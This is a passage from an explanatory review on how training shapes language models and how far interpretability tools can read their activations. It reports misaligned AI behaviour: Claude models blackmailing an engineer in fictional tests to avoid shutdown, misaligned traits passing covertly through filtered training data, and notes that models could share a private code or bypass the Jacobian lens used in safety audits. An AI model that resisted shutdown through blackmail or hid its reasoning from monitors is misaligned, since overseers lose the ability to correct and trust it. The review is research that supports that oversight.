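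*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested, and even the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when different judges score identical answers, and that the usual test can confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability. Loss of ability can't fully explain the effect, because Turner and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues describe, got 40% misaligned answers from a model with 14 billion parameters while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

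### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, the training data looks harmless, unlike the visibly bad data that produces emergent misalignment. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Their experiment has four steps.

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait through its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. For example, they tell it that it loves owls.
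2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists. Then they ask for its favourite animal.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that a GPT-4.1 student trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, did so 12% of the time. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Students trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher became misaligned too.

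In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy questioned whether the filter had caught everything. The researchers had removed numbers with well-known bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but subtler associations could have survived. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the lists could not identify which ones came from a teacher with the trait.

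In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested the objection more directly. They added random noise to a model's weights, then used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Google's Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. If the numbers carried meaningful associations, the noise should have obscured them and made the shift smaller. This is good evidence that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the signal.

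### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect when the teacher and the student start with identical weights.

1. The teacher takes one small training step on questions about owls. Its weights move by Δ, in the direction that most quickly reduces its error on those questions.
2. This move also slightly changes what the teacher writes when asked for numbers. For a small step, the change in its outputs is approximately *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight.
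3. The student now trains to match the teacher's outputs on the number prompts. At the start, the gap between them is *J*Δ. A step of ordinary gradient descent on the squared gap moves the student's weights by

   δ = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

   where η sets the size of the step and *J*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped.

4. To compare the directions of the two moves, multiply them together:

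   Δ·δ = η‖*J*Δ‖².

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and moves at least partly towards it whenever the teacher's number outputs have changed.

5. The teacher's move was the steepest way to reduce the error on owl questions. Any sufficiently small move that goes partly in that direction also reduces the error. The student therefore becomes more like the teacher on owl questions, which it has never seen.

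A made-up network with two weights, both starting at zero, shows how this works. Its number output is *w*₁ and its owl output is *w*₁ + *w*₂. Training the teacher on owls raises both of its weights to 0.1, which gives an owl output of 0.2 and a number output of 0.1. Training the student to match the teacher's number output raises *w*₁ to 0.1 and leaves *w*₂ at zero. The student's owl output is then 0.1, half the teacher's, although it was trained only on numbers.

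Now suppose the student is a different base model, in which the owl output is *w*₂ − *w*₁. Matching the teacher's number still raises *w*₁ to 0.1, but the owl output falls to −0.1. The link between numbers and owls is a coincidence of each network's weights, so there is no reason to expect the same link in another network. Real networks have billions of weights, and across unrelated models these coincidences should mostly cancel out.

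In *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a small teacher network learned to read handwritten digits. A student network with the same starting weights then learned to match the teacher's six extra outputs, which did not stand for any digit, using only random noise as input. The student could then read digits almost as well as the teacher.

A shared start is not always enough, because the outputs that the student copies must also respond to the change in the teacher. In another test, Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then had the student copy only the teacher's outputs on digits. Small convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, passed on essentially none of the confusion, while a narrow network of a simpler type passed on about 41% of it. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) finds that transfer can also disappear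 if the inputs are too structured, whereas random noise involves the whole network and allows transfer to continue.

The theorem covers only the student's first small step. Zhang and Chen found that increasing the change in the teacher improved transfer to the student at first, but eventually made it worse.

### What happens in language models

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the best-known experiment, because the owl-loving teacher got its preference from a prompt. Its weights never changed, so there was no Δ for the student to follow. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" works much like steering, because it shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly consistent direction. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers then teaches the student to produce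 a similar shift without the prompt.

They tested both halves of this explanation. When they removed the direction from the teacher as it wrote its numbers, nearly all the transfer disappeared. Cancelling the corresponding shift in the student removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. The direction also helped predict which preferences would transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the effect of steering the original model correlated at 0.75 with the preference the student learned. Preferences for the four animals where steering had no effect, including raccoons and giraffes, did not transfer.

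Their account also explains why the effect mostly fails to transfer between different models. Steering a model towards cats obviously changes what it writes about animals, but it also accidentally changes which numbers it picks. The filter removes the writing about animals and leaves the effect on numbers, which is specific to that model. Blank and colleagues checked this with Qwen and OLMo, an open model from another developer. Steering either model towards a trait made it better at predicting number lists it had generated with that trait, but steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

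The explanation of subliminal learning still has serious gaps. The theorem describes ordinary gradient descent, but that method did not produce subliminal learning in these language models. It took an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and Blank and colleagues say they have no principled explanation for this. Hadley and Gultepe also disagree with Blank and colleagues about the mechanism. In Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found the teacher's direction in students of steered teachers but not in students of prompted teachers. The students of prompted teachers still picked up the preference, in Llama's case almost completely.

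Researchers also dispute how robust the effect is. Much of the work uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A table of 3,584 by 3,584 weights has about 12.8 million entries, while a LoRA addition of rank 8 has about 57,000. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the transfer was weak when the rank was too low or too high, and vanished when all the weights could change.

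The transfer also depended on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves up to 98% of the time, compared with 9% before training. When they switched to Qwen's usual prompt, the rate fell to 1%.

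A reply on the forum LessWrong, *subliminal learning happens at every rank*, argues that the apparent limits on rank came from the training settings. When its experiments adjusted the learning rate for each rank and used up to a million examples instead of 10,000, the preference transferred at every rank and under full fine-tuning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new kinds of training task. The effect is real and fairly general, but its strength varies a lot with details that nobody can yet fully explain.

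The reply also gives an example of coarse measurement making a gradual change look sudden. In one run, the student almost never named a cat for the first thousand steps, then suddenly did so often. The probability it gave to "cat" had been rising smoothly from the start, but the usual way of sampling answers excludes unlikely words, which hid the increase.

### Two Claudes in conversation

A third case involves no special fine-tuning. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on the model's testing, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given little or no instruction. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, often with expressions of gratitude, Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or almost empty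 messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

The closest thing to a control was a set of automated tests in which the model had a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. Having a task made the drift much less common, but about 13% of those conversations still reached the same state within 50 turns.

Feedback between the copies is a plausible explanation. Each reply becomes part of the other copy's input, so a slight tendency can grow over the conversation. If a theme became 10% stronger with every turn, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns. A person would usually change the subject or end the conversation, but a second copy has the same tendencies as the first. Feedback does not explain where the tendency came from, or why it led to spirituality rather than mathematics or jokes. The evidence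 is weaker than in the other two cases because the card describes a pattern but no experiment that isolates its cause.

### The Persona Selection Model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose a general way to predict such surprises. During pre-training, the long first stage of next-word prediction, a language model learns to imitate the real people, fictional characters and fictional machines in its training text. Later training selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would respond to the request as the example does. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

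The reasoning resembles weighing evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious assistant would put a security flaw in half its answers, while a well-meaning one would do so by mistake in 1%. After one flawed answer, the probability of malice rises to 34%, and after two it reaches 96%. If the user had asked for flawed code, however, both kinds of assistant would have supplied it, and the probability would stay at 1%. This calculation shows why the same code could have such different effects in the experiments with and without a legitimate request, although training doesn't literally carry it out.

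The idea also fits stranger results that Marks and colleagues describe. Models trained to use archaic names for birds began to say that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to act as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had no examples to imitate. When researchers wrote the start of a thought about Claude Opus 4's "secret goal", the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. It is hard to see how its training would have rewarded that goal.

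Subliminal learning fits the model proposed by Marks and colleagues less well. Nobody can say what sort of character would continue a list with 412 instead of 413, so asking which character would produce that output isn't useful. The trait that transfers may belong to a character, but how it transfers depends on accidental features of the weights. Their model allows for the spiritually inclined Assistant seen in conversations between Claudes, but did not predict it.

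Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. On what they call the operating system view, the language model is only a kind of simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in horror fiction, the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, note that such goals might be "alien or inscrutable", in which case studying the Assistant's character would reveal little about them. Marks and colleagues say that behaviour unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against their account. None of the three cases is a clear example, because owl-loving and spiritual assistants are easy to imagine, even if the way they arise is strange.

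*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* raises a different objection, arguing that researchers should explain emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from data, by measuring how training examples relate to what the model already represents, instead of comparing models to people. The two approaches may be compatible, since a persona could be how the network represents a large group of related texts. But a similarity measure would give numerical predictions, whereas people can easily disagree about what sort of character would write a given sentence.

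### Can developers predict what training will teach?

Some partial predictions already work. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how well aligned a model's answers to test questions would be after narrow fine-tuning, using its activations on those questions before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that activation of the toxic persona feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad. Their behavioural test detected misalignment only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. However, they were looking for a problem they already knew about, and a developer facing an unfamiliar one would not know which feature to watch.

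The same question arises when developers try to teach good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three such tests. The study compared several kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
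|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last result is the most surprising, because the model only advises someone else in the training data, whereas in the test it acts on its own and faces the dilemma itself. Yet this training matched the best result from examples much closer to the test, with less than a twenty-eighth of the text. It also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The training's success depended on having Claude rewrite the answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with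 no extra training.

Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs also cut the rate of blackmail, from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that earlier safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave. Consistent with this, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical alignment fine-tuning but ended up with different values, because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

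Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in the blackmail test, and its rate of blackmail there fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who looked only at the test would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey is more pessimistic about the overall record. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes that Kutasov and colleagues report, since they found their best methods by building many datasets and testing each one. Examples of good behaviour helped less than they expected. They were also surprised that adding descriptions of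 software tools to ordinary safety exercises substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools were useless for the exercises.

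## How much of a model's internal activity can people read?

If developers could read a model's activations, they would have to guess less about what training had taught it. Researchers can start with a single neuron. It produces one number for each token, so they can collect the passages that make this number largest and look for what the passages have in common. If every passage mentions the colour blue, and raising the neuron's value makes the model write about blue things, then "blue" is a good label.

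Many neurons seemed hard to interpret this way. The most famous, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls two attempts from 2023. Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant the person rating it couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

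### Three features in two numbers

The leading explanation for these neurons was superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features' directions overlap, though this causes some interference.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs three features: cats, cars and poems. It can give each feature a direction of length one, with 120 degrees between any two:

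cats = (0.5, 0.87), cars = (0.5, −0.87), poems = (−1, 0)

A text about cats produces the activations (0.5, 0.87), and a text about cats and cars produces the sum of the cat and car directions, (1, 0). A later layer measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero.

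| The text is about | Activations | Cats | Cars | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poems | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cats and cars | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that is active alone comes through perfectly. When two are active together, each comes through at half strength, and when all three are, they cancel out. The trick works only if features are rarely active together, which is plausible for language, since most sentences are about only a few subjects. The first neuron has the same value, 0.5, for cats and for cars, so anyone who studied it alone would see it respond to both for no apparent reason.

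Any two directions in the example have an overlap, or dot product, of −0.5. The layers in Qwen 2.5 7B have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have an overlap of only about 0.017, positive or negative. A network of that width could therefore hold far more than 3,584 features with little interference.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez and colleagues point out, and polysemantic neurons don't prove it. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways polysemantic neurons can arise. In the simplest, the model has enough dimensions to represent the features without interference, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. If cats are represented by (0.71, 0.71) and cars by (0.71, −0.71), the two directions are at right angles and don't interfere, yet the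 first neuron responds equally to both.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that don't match individual neurons, researchers have to find those directions. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the model's activations. OpenAI's researchers used one to find the "toxic persona" feature. The method has five steps.

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and save the activations *h* from one place, such as the output of a single layer.
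2. An encoder turns *h* into a much longer list *z*, with one number for each candidate feature. It computes *z* = σ(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are weights that it learns and σ is a simple rule such as turning negatives into zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild *h*. It multiplies each number in *z* by the direction of its feature and adds up the results to get a copy, *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts both parts to make the following total as small as possible:

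   ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + …)

   The first term is the error in the copy. The second is a penalty on using features, and λ sets how much it counts.

5. Researchers read the texts that activate each feature most, give it a label, and check the label by ablating or steering the feature.

The penalty selects among lists that rebuild the same activations. In the earlier example, a text about cats and cars has activations (1, 0). The list *z* = (1, 1, 0) rebuilds them exactly, but so does (2, 2, 1), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The penalty selects (1, 1, 0), which has the smaller total and correctly describes the text. It selects the wrong list for a text about all three subjects. The activations are then (0, 0), and the list with the smallest total is (0, 0, 0), which would mean that no feature is present.

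Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but a tiny change to *z* usually leaves that number the same, so the penalty wouldn't indicate which way to adjust the autoencoder during training. Penalising the total, however, would let the autoencoder halve the penalty and still produce the same copy, by halving every number in *z* and doubling the length of every direction. Developers typically prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

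By mid-2024, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters, and they have since found millions. Many of them are much easier to label than neurons. But a feature can look meaningful and still have very little effect on what the model does. The autoencoder is trained to copy activations accurately, so it learns whatever patterns appear regularly in them, including ones that later layers ignore. For example, OpenAI's researchers tested 1,000 features by steering, and only ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment. Ablating the features that mattered most to a truth probe also rarely changed a model's answers.

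Autoencoders can also find labelled features in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. A random network may pass on some of the structure already in the text. The usual summary scores are often too crude to distinguish these features from ones that reflect something the model learned. Barez and colleagues list other failures, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when the same autoencoder is trained from a different random start.

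### The dispute over neurons

People who use an autoencoder are also studying a second network instead of the model they care about. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that using autoencoders had mostly been a mistake, because researchers had misread the neurons.

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Other odd mixtures make sense once we know how they developed. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". Later in training it detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination looks arbitrary in the finished neuron, but each step extends the one before. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation.

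Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. They did not mix unrelated things more often, as they should have if a shortage of neurons caused the mixing. This is good evidence against superposition in that network, though an image classifier has a much narrower job than a chatbot.

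The main estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on the threshold below which an activation is ignored. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other sea voyages and steam engines, so the threshold determines whether it counts as having one job or several. Cammarata acknowledges this and offers the figures only as a rough guide.

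*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports more exact tests on another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in three ways.

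- A second model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is an easy comparison, since most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's subject.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron token by token where its activation was high. Putting the simulated values into the network repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
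- Agents wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most informative because it checks a description against what the neuron does for the model. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined what neurons output rather than what activates them. Whatever activates a neuron, it adds the same fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the layer's running total, so it can respond to several things while contributing only one. For example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", even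 though the inputs seem unrelated.

Shone and Dunlap translated neurons' contributions into words and tested the translations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its contribution also kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

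So the researchers of 2023 may have been right about what activates neurons but too pessimistic about whether people can read them. Arora and colleagues had already found in January 2026 that neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring the features. Shone and Dunlap add some practical support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they steered models with single neurons about as well as with trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

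Critics mostly object to the conclusion that models are now easy to understand. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because labelling each neuron doesn't explain what thousands of them do together. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that outsiders can't tell whether the methods work on companies' private models, but expects at least some of them to carry over.

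inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, put numbers on the problem of size. The 92.2% figure comes from a single model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. In each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks, and they left one further block, which is always on, untouched. Over dozens of layers that is still many thousands of neurons for one token. inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models therefore use a smaller part of themselves at a time and still leave people more to read.

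### The Jacobian lens

Neurons and autoencoder features have no words attached, so a person or another model has to label them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that produces words directly. It is named after the Jacobian, a table of derivatives.

1. Take the activations *h* for one token at some middle layer. Nudge one of the numbers slightly and see how much each number in the final layer changes, both for that token and for the ones after it. The change divided by the nudge is a derivative, and the table holds one for every pair of numbers.
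2. Compute this table at many positions in 1,000 different texts and take the average:

   *J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(middle layer)

3. To read the activations from a new text, multiply them by *J* and then apply the model's own last step, which turns the final layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

Averaging across texts separates an activation pattern's general effect on what the model tends to say from its effect in a single text. In an invented example, a pattern raises the score of "spider" by 2, 1 and 3 in three texts. It raises "eight" by 3 in the first, which is a question about legs, but lowers it by 1 and 2 in the others. The averages are 2 for "spider" and 0 for "eight", so the lens labels the pattern "spider".

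An older tool, the logit lens, doesn't use the table and reads a middle layer's output as if it came from the last layer. This works well near the end of the network but badly earlier on, because the remaining layers change how the model represents information.

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. The vocabulary has more tokens than a layer has numbers, so some mixture of these directions could reproduce almost any activations, which would make the readout meaningless. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow mixtures of only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, with no negative amounts. They call the set of activations that fit these rules J-space.

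### What J-space does

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount of "Rugby" and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

The lens also picks up steps that never appear in the text. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing this internal "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the hidden step produced the answer that fit the new step in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

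The model has some control over these contents. It was told to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head, and during the copying the lens showed "nine" and later "seven". When told to ignore a subject, the model only partly succeeded, because the subject still appeared more often than when nobody had mentioned it.

The model can use one J-space entry for several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the basic swap worked only 76 times, and doubling its strength raised that to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens directions for number words don't match the way it represents them.

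J-space is surprisingly small, never accounting for more than 10% of the total variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether it matters more than its size suggests. They built the model's full representation of a concept without using the lens, split it into a J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

| Test | J-space share of the concept's variance | Success when swapping the J-space part | Success when swapping the rest |
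|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item (new item reaches the top five answers) | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Answer a two-step question (answer changes to match) | About 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

Even the smaller effects in the last column mostly passed through J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-space values fixed, so that later layers couldn't put the new concept back into J-space, the 28% effect fell to 6% and the 5% effect fell to zero.

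J-space can also hold only a limited amount at once. About 25 directions are typically active at a time, but many of them describe the same thing. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the readout at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list contained only animals, the readout soon filled with animal names, including some the model had not reached yet.

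### What survives without it

Much of the model's computation happens outside J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

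A test with line lengths gave an even clearer result: Sonnet 4.5 used a character count in two tasks, but the lens could read it in only one. To continue a text with lines of even length, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens readout. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and changing them changed its answer from 46 to 65.

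The broadest test suppressed J-space altogether. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the model still produced fluent text and that it classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before.

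Performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero under the heaviest suppression. Summaries, translations and sonnets were worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results in its activations. Descriptions of experience became flat and mechanical, whether the model was describing itself or an imagined person waiting for bad news.

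These results led Gurnee and colleagues to compare J-space with the global workspace, a theory about how the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate thought. They note that the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back, whereas the broadcasting they found happens within a single forward pass. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

### Where the lens fails

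The basic lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss concepts that take a phrase to express. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, though Gurnee and colleagues can't rule out that those layers contain readable content the lens misses. They also found that later layers amplify some autoencoder features even more strongly than the lens directions, which suggests that J-space only approximates whatever workspace the model has.

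Anthropic already uses the lens in safety audits, so it matters what the lens misses. If a model can continue a Spanish passage without using J-space, harmful behaviour that has become automatic through training might bypass J-space too, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

Some of the flaws are easier to fix. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that certain positions in a text produce very noisy derivatives, which corrupt the average. Their version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, computes a table for each and then combines the tables, giving little weight to clusters that produce poor readings. It found the hidden steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, so some of what the original missed was readable.

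### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary sentences rather than single tokens. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses text instead of a long list of features. One language model receives the activations and writes a description, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activations closely match the originals, so the first model has to include the information needed to rebuild them.

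The error in the copy then gives a measure of how much the words missed:

share rebuilt = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *m*‖²)

Here *m* is the average activation, which is the best guess without a description. If guessing the average gives an error of 100 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 30, the description accounts for 70% of the variance. Few other methods of explaining activations include a measure of what they leave out.

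A low score may mean that the first model left something out, that the second failed to use the information in the description, or that no description of that length could have been enough. A high score can also mislead, because the two models could develop a private code in which a choice of synonym or punctuation carries information that no human reader would notice. One way to check for this is to paraphrase the description before the second model reads it. If the copy gets much worse, the second model was relying on the exact wording as well as the meaning.

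The score also weights all variance equally, so a description could rebuild 90% of the activations and still leave out the small part that determines the answer. The J-space experiments show why this is a risk.

Natural language autoencoders are one of several methods that train one model to explain the activations of another. Barez and colleagues report that these methods usually work better when the explainer starts as a copy of the model it explains, which suggests that a model already holds much of what it needs to describe itself. But they also cite evidence that explainers can do well on standard tests without any access to the activations, by working from the text alone. In another result they cite, AI agents with activation-reading tools were no better at predicting what a model would do in altered situations than agents that had only the transcript.

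### Unread and unreadable

Each method gives a different answer to the question of how much people can read, partly because each counts something different.

| Method and model | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling neurons in Qwen3-32B (Cammarata) | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Simulating neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Tigges and colleagues) | Repairable damage that the simulation repaired, at high activations | 73% |
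| Tracing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts that gave satisfying insight | About a quarter |
| Jacobian lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Gurnee and colleagues) | Variance in the activations | At most 10% |

The percentages can't be added or ranked. The first is based on a count of labels and the last on the size of a signal, and neither is the share of a model's behaviour that people can explain. For both kinds of autoencoder, the natural measure is the share of the activations it rebuilds. With a sparse autoencoder, this share depends on how many features the designers allow and how heavily they penalise using them.

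The Jacobian lens covers only 10% of Claude's activity, but that doesn't mean the other 90% is beyond human understanding. Much of it seems to be mundane. Gurnee and colleagues found that the autoencoder features outside J-space were mostly about grammar and bookkeeping, which people can describe well with a different tool. The character count was also missing from the lens's readout while the model was breaking lines, even though people easily understand line length.

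The share of neurons that researchers could interpret rose from 1.7% in 2023 to about 90% in 2026. The models and standards were different, but at least part of the increase came from better tools. Activity can also stay unread because nobody is trying to read it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work, towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Some of the activity that is still unread may involve concepts that people lack, but a low score from one of these tools is not evidence of that.

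## Do models use features and concepts that people lack?

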